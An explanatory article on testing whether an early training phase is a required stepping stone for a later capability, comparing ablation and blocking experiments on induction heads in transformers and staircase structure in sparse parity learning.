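# Stepping stone or resemblance: testing whether an early training phase is needed for a later capability

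## The question and the two kinds of experiment

Training changes a neural network's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) in many thousands of small steps. For a stretch of those steps, the network often follows one simple strategy, which later gives way to a more elaborate one. The early strategy can look like a cruder version of the later ability, but this resemblance doesn't show that the network needed it. Researchers use two kinds of experiment to test whether it did. In an ablation, they disable the early mechanism in the finished network. In a blocking experiment, they train a new network and prevent the early mechanism from forming, or at least weaken it. The two experiments can disagree because a network may no longer use a mechanism it needed for learning, or may use one it could have done without.

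### Copying first, tasks later

Language models are a well-studied case. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the loss falls as predictions improve. Transformers, the usual design for such models, are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones.

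*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed one kind of attention head through the training of 34 transformers at the AI company Anthropic. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, usually to copy it. If the text contains [A][B] and later [A] again, the head makes [B] more likely. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position the token just before it. The induction head finds the position whose record matches the current token A and raises the probability of B, the token at that position. This works for any A and B, so a memorised table of word pairs could not do the same job.

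The effect shows up in ordinary prose. The name "Dursleys" appears repeatedly in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, and a model with working induction heads gets better at predicting the ending "leys". The same model gets worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" has always followed "Mrs" until then.

Researchers find induction heads with a probe, a test that detects one particular pattern in a network's internals. They feed the model a string of random tokens twice. During the second pass, they measure how strongly each head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of English doesn't help the model predict them.

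Researchers can apply the probe at many points in training if they have checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved along the way. The Pythia models, a public family of language models from 2023, come with 154 checkpoints per model size. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) uses them to date the formation of attention mechanisms in a model of about a billion weights. Olsson and colleagues had earlier seen induction heads form abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using context. Before it, the loss at the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 nats (units of the natural logarithm) below the loss at the 50th. Afterwards the gap was about 0.4 nats, which amounts to giving the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The change was big enough to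 leave a bump in the overall loss curve.

Such an abrupt episode goes by the name of phase change, or breakthrough. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, locate it with a formula. For a measurement f taken at training step t, and a fixed interval Δ, the break is the t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

In words, it is the point where the gain just after t most exceeds the gain just before.

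The later ability is in-context learning, which means using examples or patterns in the prompt to do a task, without any change to the weights. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) gives an example prompt that pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then stops at Egypt. The right continuation is "Cairo", which a model cannot copy because the word is not in the prompt.

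Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that a different set of heads matters most for tasks specified by examples. These are function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the prompt's examples demonstrate. In the Pythia models they appeared around step 16,000 of 143,000, long after the induction heads, which appeared around step 1,000. Many had scored high as induction heads earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. They conjectured that induction heads are a stepping stone to the more capable function-vector mechanism. They also considered a rival conjecture, that heads which seem to convert really combine induction with some other mechanism, and their induction score falls as their attention is divided among more functions. They leaned towards the stepping-stone conjecture and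 said it could be tested by removing induction heads during training and seeing what happens to the function-vector heads. Şahin and colleagues held that a causal intervention on training was necessary to understand what the emergence of induction heads implies.

### The possible verdicts

The copying period is an early phase, meaning a stretch of training in which the model's behaviour or internals follow one identifiable strategy that later changes. The target capability is the later ability that may depend on that phase. Here, it is the ability to do new tasks from examples.

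An early phase is a required stepping stone if the target capability does not form without it under the stated architecture, data, optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and training budget. It is a helpful stepping stone if the capability still forms without it, but later or more weakly. If the capability forms equally well without it, the relationship is resemblance, meaning that the two share behaviour, scores or components but the sharing made no difference to the outcome. If the capability forms sooner or better without it, the early phase is a hindering phase.

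A permanent part is a component that forms early and stays in use in the final algorithm, unlike a phase that the network leaves behind. The term describes how the finished network works but doesn't settle whether training could have reached the same ability another way. A component can therefore be a permanent part of a normally trained network without being a required stepping stone.

A conclusion about whether a phase is needed has to specify the training setting. A phase that a small network needs in order to learn the capability within 10,000 steps may be unnecessary for a larger network, or for the same network trained for 100,000 steps.

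### Why observation cannot decide

The fact that one capability appears before another is weak evidence that the second depends on the first, because easy things tend to come before hard things either way. Both may also have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility against their own hypothesis. They suggested that the phase change might be when a model learns to combine the work of heads in different layers, which would separately make possible induction heads and many other mechanisms. These would then appear together although neither produced the other. Sparse sampling also makes the order harder to establish. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 points in time for their large models, and Yin and Steinhardt had eight checkpoints per model. In the Pythia runs, accuracy on tasks from examples began to climb at about the time the induction heads appeared, well before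 the function-vector heads did, so the timing fits more than one explanation.

Similar outputs are also weak evidence that a later capability depends on an earlier phase. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on prompts that show two images with labels and then ask for the label of a query image. There were five possible labels, so random guessing would give 20% accuracy. The networks first settled at about 50%, because they had learned to guess between the two labels in the prompt, and later jumped to nearly 100%. The early strategy looks like part of the solution, since the finished network also answers with a label from the prompt. But this resemblance doesn't show that a network that skipped the guessing phase would have failed to learn to match the query image to its label.

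Reuse of the same heads is the most tempting of the three kinds of evidence, but it does not show that the later mechanism needed the earlier one. The later mechanism may settle in a particular head because that head is in a convenient layer, and might have settled in a nearby head if the first had been unavailable. The effect of a reused component can even change sign. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes an experiment on prompts that mention an event and its starting year, in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The researchers replaced the model's internal record of the year with the record from a prompt that gave a different year. At step 1,000, this raised the largest model's score by 0.319, so the correct record had been lowering the score. In the mature model, the same substitution lowered the score by 0.733. The paper reports this reversal at all three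 sizes. Knowing only that the model carried the year throughout would not have been enough to predict it.

### Two costs, each with its control

Ablation begins with a finished model and a score P for the target capability. Researchers disable a component by setting its output to zero or, as Yin and Steinhardt preferred, by replacing it with its average output, which disturbs the rest of the network less. Disabling almost anything does some harm, so the relevant quantity is the harm beyond what comparable random components would cause:

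ablation cost = P(model with random components disabled) − P(model with the component disabled)

"Comparable" means the same number of components of the same kind, preferably from the same layers. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a clear example of this comparison. The researchers zeroed the output of every induction head in language models that were predicting synthetic token sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. A model with 3 billion weights lost much of its accuracy but stayed above chance. Disabling an equal number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect, so disabling the induction heads reduced accuracy on this task much more than disabling comparable heads.

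That result concerns finished models. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) defines its terms suitably narrowly for such cases. It calls an internal feature "necessary" if suppressing it degrades reasoning, uses matched random interventions to check whether the effect is specific, and limits its causal claim to interventions within a fixed trained model.

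How much an ablation reduces measured performance also depends on the test. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, disabled the heads that copy text token by token and found that models then paraphrased passages they would otherwise have reproduced word for word. Performance would drop sharply on a test of exact wording but might hardly change on a test of meaning.

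A small drop in performance when a mechanism is removed also doesn't prove that the mechanism is unused, because networks contain redundant parts. Singh and colleagues disabled the second-layer heads of their small transformer one at a time and saw almost no effect, apart from a drop of about one percentage point for the strongest head. But that head still reached about 98% with the other seven disabled, and those seven did equally well without it. Disabling heads only one at a time would therefore have led a researcher to dismiss most of the working heads.

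Blocking cost concerns a new training run. It comes in two forms, a shortfall in performance at some step T and a delay in reaching some level c:

shortfall at step T = P(control run at T) − P(blocked run at T)

delay to level c = (step at which the blocked run reaches c) − (step at which the control run reaches c)

The matched control run uses the same data, starting weights and number of steps as the blocked run, but its intervention, which is the same size, targets something else. Researchers also train an ordinary run with neither intervention to measure the effect of the control intervention itself. If the blocked run never reaches c, they know only a lower limit on the delay. A negative delay suggests that the early phase hinders the later capability.

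Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment close to this. They trained new networks with only one second-layer head active from the first step. Each network eventually matched the accuracy of the full one, though it took longer. The extra heads in this experiment therefore sped up learning but were not required for it, which no ablation of the finished network could have shown.

### An invented example

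The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a small network learns to put lists of words in alphabetical order. Early in training it sorts only by first letter, using one attention head, the first-letter head. Later it can also order words that share a first letter, which is the target capability. The training budget is 100,000 steps, and the level c is 80% accuracy. The table shows two hypothetical outcomes.

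| Invented measurement | Needed, then dropped | Used, but replaceable |
|---|---|---|
| Finished network | 95% | 95% |
| Random head disabled | 94% | 94% |
| First-letter head disabled | 93% | 40% |
| Ablation cost | 1 point | 54 points |
| Control run at step 100,000 | 94% | 94% |
| Blocked run at step 100,000 | 31% | 93% |
| Shortfall | 63 points | 1 point |
| Control run reaches 80% | step 40,000 | step 40,000 |
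| Blocked run reaches 80% | not within the budget | step 43,000 |
| Delay | more than 60,000 steps | 3,000 steps |

A researcher who ran only the ablation would draw the wrong conclusion in both cases. In the "needed, then dropped" column, the network that never had the early phase stays at 31%. The phase looks irrelevant in the ablation because the finished network performs almost as well without its first-letter head. In the "used, but replaceable" column, the blocked network still reaches 93%, perhaps by comparing whole words from the start. The ablation makes first letters look necessary for everything learned later, because the finished network's performance collapses without the head.

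How to interpret the 3,000-step delay depends on how much training runs normally vary. If control runs with different random starting weights reach 80% anywhere between step 37,000 and step 44,000, a single delay of that size is within the normal variation, and the conclusion is resemblance. If the delay persists over many pairs of runs, the phase was a helpful stepping stone. In both cases, the head is a permanent part of the normally trained network.

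### Leftovers from training

Biologists call a structure vestigial when it has lost the function it once had, like the human tailbone. A network component is similar if removing it after training does little harm but blocking it during training does a lot, provided that spare components aren't compensating for its removal. Singh and colleagues found a mild case in their small transformer. The first-layer heads can influence the answer directly or by feeding the induction heads above them. When the researchers cut only the direct route in the finished network, accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. The same cut did more damage at earlier checkpoints. The direct route had once been useful and had become a leftover, while the heads still fed the induction heads. The experiment does not establish whether the network needed the direct route in order to learn, because nobody blocked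 it during training.

Naomi Saphra, then a postdoctoral researcher at New York University, who co-wrote the paper by Chen and colleagues, made the general argument for studying training history in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023). She criticized explaining a network from its final state alone, as naturalists before Darwin explained the traits of animals without asking how they arose. For example, a nesting bird that feeds a cuckoo chick seems generous until one knows the history. She listed several facts about features that a finished network can hide. One feature may depend on an earlier one, as a complex eye depends on earlier light sensing. Features may compete, as a keen sense of smell can reduce reliance on sight. Others may be vestigial, or side effects of training that never did anything.

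In an example from her own work, her co-authors had trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found that the results fell into clusters that generalised differently. Before concluding that runs got trapped in different regions, they had to rule out that one cluster was an earlier stage of the other, made up of slower runs that had not yet reached it. Only intermediate checkpoints could distinguish these explanations. They showed that many runs became more firmly fixed in their cluster as training continued, though some moved to the better one.

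Saphra advised repeating any analysis at several checkpoints. She did not claim that this would be enough, and wrote that causal claims require interventions. Chen and colleagues added that interventions on a finished network, like analyses of the final snapshot, do not show what the network needed while learning. Such interventions test only what it needs at test time, and even there they can mislead, because removing a component that is heavily entangled with others can break functions it never performed.

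### Success and failure do not weigh the same

Suppose researchers block an early phase, confirm that the block worked, and find that the target capability forms anyway. That one run shows that the phase is not necessary in that setting, because if it were, the capability would never form without it. More runs may be needed to learn whether the phase helps.

The result then depends almost entirely on confirming that the block worked. The check has to cover all heads, not just the ones the researchers meant to suppress, because other heads may grow stronger. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compares the effect of interventions on training in two Pythia models. In the model with 14 million weights, the heads' induction scores mostly moved in the same direction. In the model with 160 million, some heads grew much weaker while others grew stronger, as if to compensate. The check also has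 to include the behaviour, here the ability to repeat random strings. Incomplete suppression narrows the conclusion. If a tenth of the copying ability survives, the run shows that the capability does not need copying at full strength, but that tenth may still have been enough to serve as a stepping stone.

If the capability fails to form, the result is harder to interpret. The run may have been too short, in which case the early phase may speed up the capability without being required for it. Or the intervention may have damaged something else the capability needs. Researchers can extend the run, compare it with the matched control, and check that unrelated abilities of similar difficulty are intact. They can also remove the block partway through the run and see whether the capability then appears. Each of these checks makes damage a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. Showing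 that the early phase is necessary therefore requires repeated failures across several random seeds, alongside control runs that succeed.

### Six ways to block

The gentlest method is to mask the loss, which means leaving certain positions in the text out of it so that errors there no longer change the weights. The model still reads those tokens, but it has fewer predictions to learn from, so a control run has to mask the same number of positions at random. When Şahin and colleagues masked the positions that an induction head could predict, accuracy at repeating random strings was 13.3% at step 5,000, compared with 93.5% with random masking and 93.7% in the ordinary run. Both masked runs left out the same number of positions, so the difference between them came from which positions were masked.

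A penalty acts on the mechanism more directly. Researchers add a term to the loss that grows with the unwanted pattern, multiplied by a constant that sets its strength, as Chen and colleagues did with attention between grammatically related words. The same information may still reach the later layers by a route the penalty does not measure. As a check, researchers can look for that information elsewhere in the network and train a control with an equally strong penalty on an unrelated pattern.

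Researchers can also change the data, and Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, derive which data to change. They start from susceptibilities, which measure how much some property of the network's internal structure shifts when the data shift slightly. If h describes the mix of training data, μ the structural properties and χ the table of susceptibilities, then for small changes

dμ = χ dh

Wang and Murfet invert the relation to find the change in data that would produce a desired change in structure. They compute dh = χ⁺ dμ, where the pseudoinverse χ⁺ picks out the smallest adequate change in the data. In a language model with 3 million parameters, the induction mechanism formed sooner when they gave more weight to the tokens most closely tied to induction, and later or not at all when they gave those tokens less weight. The method assumes that ordinary training finds the solutions that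 a certain statistical theory favours, which they describe as a hypothesis with some support. Changing the data is a flawed way to block the mechanism, because the examples that teach copying may also teach the target capability. A control run should reweight other tokens by the same amount, and both runs should use the same unaltered test.

In clamping, at every training step, researchers overwrite chosen activations, the intermediate values that a network computes on its way to an answer, and let the remaining weights learn around them. Singh and colleagues built software for this, modeled on optogenetics, in which neuroscientists switch nerve cells on and off with light. They clamped activations because fixing weights at their end-of-training values was not enough for their purpose. Clamping can hold a component at zero or supply it ready-made. When Singh and colleagues supplied all of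 the first layer's work from the start, the phase change shrank from about 200,000 iterations to about 75,000, which indicates that the rest of the network had been held back partly by the absence of that work.

They explained the abruptness with a toy problem in which a network has to learn three lists of numbers, a, b and c, and the loss depends only on their products:

L = ½ Σ (aᵢ* bⱼ* cₖ* − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)²

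The stars mark the correct values, and the sum runs over all combinations of i, j and k. The correction to each list is proportional to the other two, so the lists barely change while all three are small, and then they all improve at once. If two of the lists are held fixed at their correct values, the third is learned smoothly. A sudden jump in ability can thus come from several gradual changes that depend on each other.

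The same logic allows an almost complete test in a very simplified model. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a transformer with 19 summary parameters, three of which together make up an induction head. When the other 16 were ablated during training, the induction head still emerged, slightly sooner than before. A test this complete isn't possible in large networks, where clamping a component may also give later layers a value they would never normally receive. A control run should clamp an unrelated component with similar activity.

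Freezing weights is an older and cruder method. *Not all parameters are born equal* (2020) held whole components of a transformer, such as its attention layers, at their random starting values while the rest trained. A frozen component still transforms its input, and the trainable parts have to adapt to the result, so freezing a component is not the same as removing it. Researchers have to probe the finished network for the early mechanism, because a random component might happen to do its job. The control is a run with the same number of weights frozen elsewhere.

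Removing a layer is the bluntest method. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) recounts from earlier work that induction heads form early in models of any size, provided they have several heads and at least two layers. A one-layer transformer does not develop them, because there is no earlier layer for the previous-token head, and it also gains little from long contexts. Olsson and colleagues called this pretty weak evidence by itself, since a one-layer model might differ from deeper ones in many other ways. Giving the one-layer model the same total size would address only part of that concern.

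Their own check was to give the missing ingredient back. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one. Olsson and colleagues altered each head so that the key at position j became a mixture of its own key and its neighbour's,

s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j − 1)

with the proportion s, between 0 and 1, learned in training. A position now carries a trace of the token before it without any help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change did acquire the improved use of context, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. The restoration makes it much less likely that one-layer models had failed for some unrelated reason. For large models Olsson and colleagues were more guarded, because induction heads could be the minimum that suffices for the improvement while other mechanisms contribute as well, or take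 over later in training.

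## Learning products of bits: where intermediate steps can be proved to matter

A language model changes in thousands of ways at once, which makes it hard to trace what depends on what. Some artificial tasks are simple enough to work out the dependence with pencil and paper. In one of them, a network receives a list of d random signs, or bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. It has to output a number that depends on only a few of them. The training examples contain the whole list and the answer, but they don't reveal which positions matter. Two possible targets are

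f = x₁x₂x₃

g = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Both depend on the same three bits, which could be anywhere in the list. A product of signs is −1 when an odd number of them are −1, so computer scientists call it a parity, or a sparse parity if it involves few of the bits. Sparse parities are hard to learn because a learner that has found only some of the bits gets the same feedback as one that has found none. For example, x₁x₂ has zero correlation with x₁x₂x₃ over random inputs. The lower terms of g provide the missing feedback. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, used this pair of functions to ask which sparse functions an ordinary network can learn efficiently.

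### How one bit leads to the next

Take a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron computes a·σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d), where the w's are weights, a scales the neuron's contribution to the output, and σ is a fixed smooth curve called the activation function. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a standard optimiser, takes one example or a small batch at a time and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error. On average, the move in weight wᵢ is proportional to

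a · E[(y − ŷ) · σ′(w·x) · xᵢ]

Here y is the right answer, ŷ is the network's output, σ′ is the slope of the curve, and E is the average over inputs.

At the start the weights are small, ŷ is near zero and the slope is almost constant. The change in wᵢ is then proportional to E[y·xᵢ], the correlation between the answer and bit i. For g this correlation is 1 for the first bit and 0 for all the others, so w₁ grows and the network begins to predict x₁.

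Once w₁ has grown, the slope varies with x₁, which adds a term proportional to w₁·E[g·x₁x₂] to the move in w₂. The average in that term is 1 because g contains x₁x₂, but the term was near zero while w₁ was near zero. Once w₂ has grown too, the slope varies with the product x₁x₂, which adds a term proportional to w₁w₂·E[g·x₁x₂x₃] to the move in w₃. The average is again 1.

For f, the same expansion gives signals proportional to w₂w₃ for the first weight, w₁w₃ for the second and w₁w₂ for the third. How fast each weight can grow therefore depends on the size of the other two, as in the toy problem with three lists that Singh and colleagues used to explain sudden jumps. Initial weights are typically about 1/√d, or 0.1 at d = 100, so the product of two weights is about 0.01. Each example adds noise of order 1, so detecting a signal of 0.01 takes about (1/0.01)² = 10,000 examples. For g, the signal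 becomes strong at each stage. SGD still needs about 100 steps, because the noise disturbs all 100 weights at once and the step size has to be about 1/d to contain it.

In simulations with 100 bits and 100 neurons, Abbe and colleagues trained networks on g with a fourth term, x₁x₂x₃x₄, added. The networks learned the terms one after another, in order of degree.

### Staircases and leaps

A function has the merged-staircase property if one can order its terms so that each brings in at most one new bit. If Sᵢ is the set of bits in the i-th term, the condition is

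|Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)| ≤ 1 for every i

The function g satisfies it, but f does not, because f's only term brings in three new bits at once. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ also satisfies it. The term x₁x₂ in g can therefore be replaced, as long as something else in the target reveals the second bit.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this yes-or-no property into a number, the leap complexity. For each possible order of the terms, one notes the largest number of new bits that any term brings in. The leap is the smallest such number over all orders:

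Leap = min over orders, max over i, of |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|

They predict that SGD needs about d^max(Leap − 1, 1) steps. The table applies this formula to several targets at d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It also gives the lower bound for linear methods, which fit a weighted sum of features fixed in advance. These methods need at least about d³ samples for any target that contains a product of three bits.

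| Target | Leap | SGD steps | Samples, linear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ (g) | 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ (f) | 3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Deleting the lower terms from g is a blocking experiment with a known answer. The early phase is when the network predicts x₁ alone, and the target capability is predicting x₁x₂x₃. Without the lower terms, the network learns the product about 9,900 steps later. The fourth target in the table can serve as a matched control, because it has as many easy terms as g but they involve bits that the product doesn't use. With this target, the network takes as long to learn the product as it does for f. So the early phase helps because it finds bits that the product also uses, not merely because it gives the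 network something easy to learn first.

An ablation would not distinguish a network that had learned from f from one that had learned from g, although only one of them had passed through the early phase. Disconnecting x₁ from either finished network would leave it unable to predict the product, and performance would drop by the same amount in both cases.

### What the theorems cover

The 2022 theorems concern networks with one wide hidden layer, a smooth activation function and small random starting weights. The inputs are uniformly random signs, and the number of relevant bits stays fixed as d grows. Training uses the squared error and fresh examples at every step. Under these conditions, Abbe and colleagues call a function strongly learnable if some constant multiple of d examples is enough to reach any chosen error level with probability at least 9/10, wherever the relevant bits are.

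A function without the merged-staircase property is not strongly learnable. The proof uses the limit of very large d, where the weights on the relevant bits start at exactly zero. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, symmetry keeps w₂ and w₃ equal, and each changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so both stay at zero. The error therefore never falls below a fixed positive level.

The converse holds with exceptions. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ has the merged-staircase property, but it doesn't change if one swaps x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ at the same time. The network's weights have the same symmetry, so it gives x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ equal coefficients, although only x₁x₃ belongs to the target. Such exceptions are rare. Abbe and colleagues proved that if one draws the coefficients of the terms at random, the function is strongly learnable with probability 1. Their proof uses the activation function (1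 + x)^L with L = 2^(8P), where P is the number of relevant bits. For three bits, that is a polynomial of degree about 17 million, which is impractical for training. A separate theorem covers simple staircases like g, for any nonzero coefficients and a broad class of smooth activation functions.

The step counts in the table have weaker support because the formula behind them is a conjecture for sign inputs. In the 2023 paper, Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for some functions of Gaussian inputs (numbers drawn from a bell curve), with the two layers trained one after the other and limits on the size of the weights. That version covers the product of three inputs, which SGD learns in about d² steps, up to logarithmic factors. If first-layer training stops much earlier, no second-layer weights can fit the target in a sufficiently narrow network.

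They also ran ordinary SGD on sign inputs at d = 100, using 300 neurons and a target whose terms contained the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The first term took roughly d steps. The next two, each a leap of four bits, took about d³ steps, and the last, a leap of five bits, took about d⁴. The error stayed flat before each leap and then dropped.

The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, in the third row of the table, fails the 2022 test, which requires learning in strict proportion to d. But by the 2023 formula, it takes about d steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Removing x₁x₂ alone should therefore add little training time in practice, while removing both lower terms multiplies the training time by about d.

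### Learning the product without the steps

Networks do learn sparse parities without lower terms if they train for long enough. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested 15 network configurations on lists of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant. Every configuration reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of 25 trials, for at least one step size. A few other configurations, including a transformer, did so only with batches of 16 or more. The number of steps grew roughly as n^(αk), where n is the length of the list, k is the number of relevant bits and α is a small constant, but the growth became steeper on longer lists.

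For a product like f, then, learning the lower terms first helps if the budget allows about d² steps, and is necessary if it allows only some multiple of d.

Most training curves showed a long plateau with no visible progress, then a sudden drop in error. Barak and colleagues found good evidence that the networks were not searching at random, though the curves look like those of a random search that eventually succeeds. Random search sometimes succeeds almost immediately, but no network did in a million trials. Runs that shared starting weights but received different examples took similar amounts of time, so the finishing time depended mainly on the starting weights.

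Their explanation is a small difference, present from the first step, between the signals for relevant and irrelevant bits. In suitable networks, the average signal is about n^(−(k−1)/2) for a relevant bit and about n^(−(k+1)/2) for an irrelevant one. With 100 bits and three relevant ones, these are 0.01 and 0.0001. The relevant weights gain on the others throughout the plateau, while the network's answers are still no better than guesses. The researchers could track this progress by measuring the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which rose gradually while the error stayed flat. For an idealised network trained with infinitely small steps, they proved that the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all the training time. Their theorem for ordinary two-layer networks assumes particular starting weights and very large batches, so it doesn't cover all the runs that succeeded.

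Hidden progress complicates the blocking experiment. Deleting the lower terms removes the phase in which the network's output follows x₁, but a network trained on f must still find the relevant bits. A researcher who checked only the output would wrongly conclude that the network had learned the full product without intermediate progress.

### Teaching a student from an unfinished teacher

The reverse test gives the early phase to a network that would otherwise struggle. In distillation, a small network, the student, learns to match the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Distillation usually uses only the finished teacher, while progressive distillation uses a series of the teacher's checkpoints, from earlier to later.

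Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, tested this on products of six bits out of 100. The teacher had 50,000 hidden neurons and each student had 100. The teacher's accuracy stayed flat for millions of steps and then rose abruptly. They picked checkpoints at the beginning, middle and end of the rise (9.7, 10.2 and 10.8 million steps). Each student learned from one checkpoint for a million steps and then from the finished teacher. Only the student that learned from the middle checkpoint reached 100% accuracy.

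The useful signal consisted mainly of single bits. During the rise, the teacher's output correlated much more strongly with each of the six relevant bits than with the other 94. These correlations faded as the teacher approached the correct answer, because a perfect parity has no correlation with any single bit. A checkpoint with lower accuracy was therefore a better teacher than the finished network. The experiments used settings that made the teacher's outputs almost pure yes-or-no answers, so the student must have benefited from the pattern of the teacher's mistakes.

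Panigrahi and colleagues also proved that checkpoints help networks with one hidden layer. To reach a fixed final error, a student with about 2^k neurons needs about 2^k·d² examples when it learns from two teacher checkpoints, and about d^(k−1) when it learns only from a nearly perfect finished teacher. At d = 100 and k = 6, these are 640,000 and 10 billion examples, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The proof assumes large batches with little noise, whereas the experiments used one example at a time.

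A similar pattern appeared in more complex data. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the best single checkpoint came from the middle of the teacher's rapid improvement, when its predictions relied most on the nearest words. Progressive distillation also improved a small version of BERT, a language model that fills in masked words, on text from Wikipedia and books. In these experiments, reliance on nearby words is a plausible counterpart of the single bits, but nobody has proved that it plays the same role.

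Panigrahi and colleagues concluded that the extra guidance was available only from intermediate checkpoints. Gupta and Karmalkar (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction*, showed that it can also be extracted from the finished teacher's first layer, where the weights remain much larger on the relevant bits. Gupta and Karmalkar first trained the student's first layer to match random mixtures of the teacher's first-layer activations, then trained the whole student on the teacher's answers. On the same task, with networks of the same sizes, this worked about as well as using a carefully chosen checkpoint, while a student taught only by the finished teacher's answers had failed after two million examples. The single-bit phase is therefore no longer visible in the finished teacher's behaviour, but its first-layer weights still indicate which bits matter.

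### How far the necessity reaches

The examples contain enough information to learn f quickly. 100 bits have 161,700 possible triples, and a program that checked them all against 40 labelled examples would almost certainly find the right one in well under a second. If the labels contain no errors, solving a system of linear equations also recovers a parity efficiently, even one with many bits. The lower bounds apply to learners with restricted access to the data. In one common model, each query returns only a noisy average of the label multiplied by some function of the input. In the 2023 paper, Abbe and colleagues proved that for sign inputs any such learner needs at least on the order of d^Leap queries, which at d = 100 is about a million for f and 100 for g. They noted that this bound does not strictly apply to SGD on single examples.

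The limits set by leap exponents also assume fresh examples at every step. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) reports that training repeatedly on the same batches breaks these limits. Abbe and colleagues had conjectured that reuse would lower the number of distinct examples needed to about d^max(Leap/2, 1), which is 1,000 for f at d = 100. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) reports that learners allowed to transform the labels before averaging can do better still on some functions of Gaussian inputs. Transforming the labels can't help with f, because its label takes only two values and any transformation just shifts and rescales them.

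The inputs matter as much as the learner. Suppose each bit has an average of 0.2 instead of 0, and write xᵢ = 0.2 + uᵢ, where uᵢ averages zero. Then

x₁x₂x₃ = 0.008 + 0.04(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) + 0.2(u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃) + u₁u₂u₃

When the input bits are biased, their product contains simpler terms that can serve as intermediate steps in learning it. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) proves that most sparse functions have a leap of one when the inputs have random biases, and that a two-layer network of finite width can then learn them with time and samples proportional to d. The hard case requires perfectly balanced random bits, which are rare in real data.

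A staircase can also fail to help when many bits matter. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) describes a target whose terms are each of the d single bits and the product of the first d/2 bits. Each term adds at most one new bit, so the merged-staircase property holds. But the single-bit terms treat all d bits equally, so they don't help identify which bits are in the product. The remaining task is to learn a parity of d/2 bits, which is hard for many gradient-based methods. The lower terms here neither help nor harm learning, whereas counting single symbols may delay a transformer's learning of pairs.

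Methods other than neural networks can also benefit from a staircase. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) analyses a method that fits a function, uses the result to adjust how much each input counts, and fits again. With slightly more than d^p samples, under suitable conditions, the method learns the part of the target reachable by leaps of at most p. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₃x₄x₆ and p = 1, that part is the first three terms. A linear method with fixed features cannot exploit the staircase because its features stay the same after it learns x₁.

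### Transformers and intermediate targets

Recent work on transformers mostly provides the steps as extra training targets, often as a chain of thought, a series of intermediate results that the model writes out before its answer. This is more like training on g than like an early phase that arises on its own.

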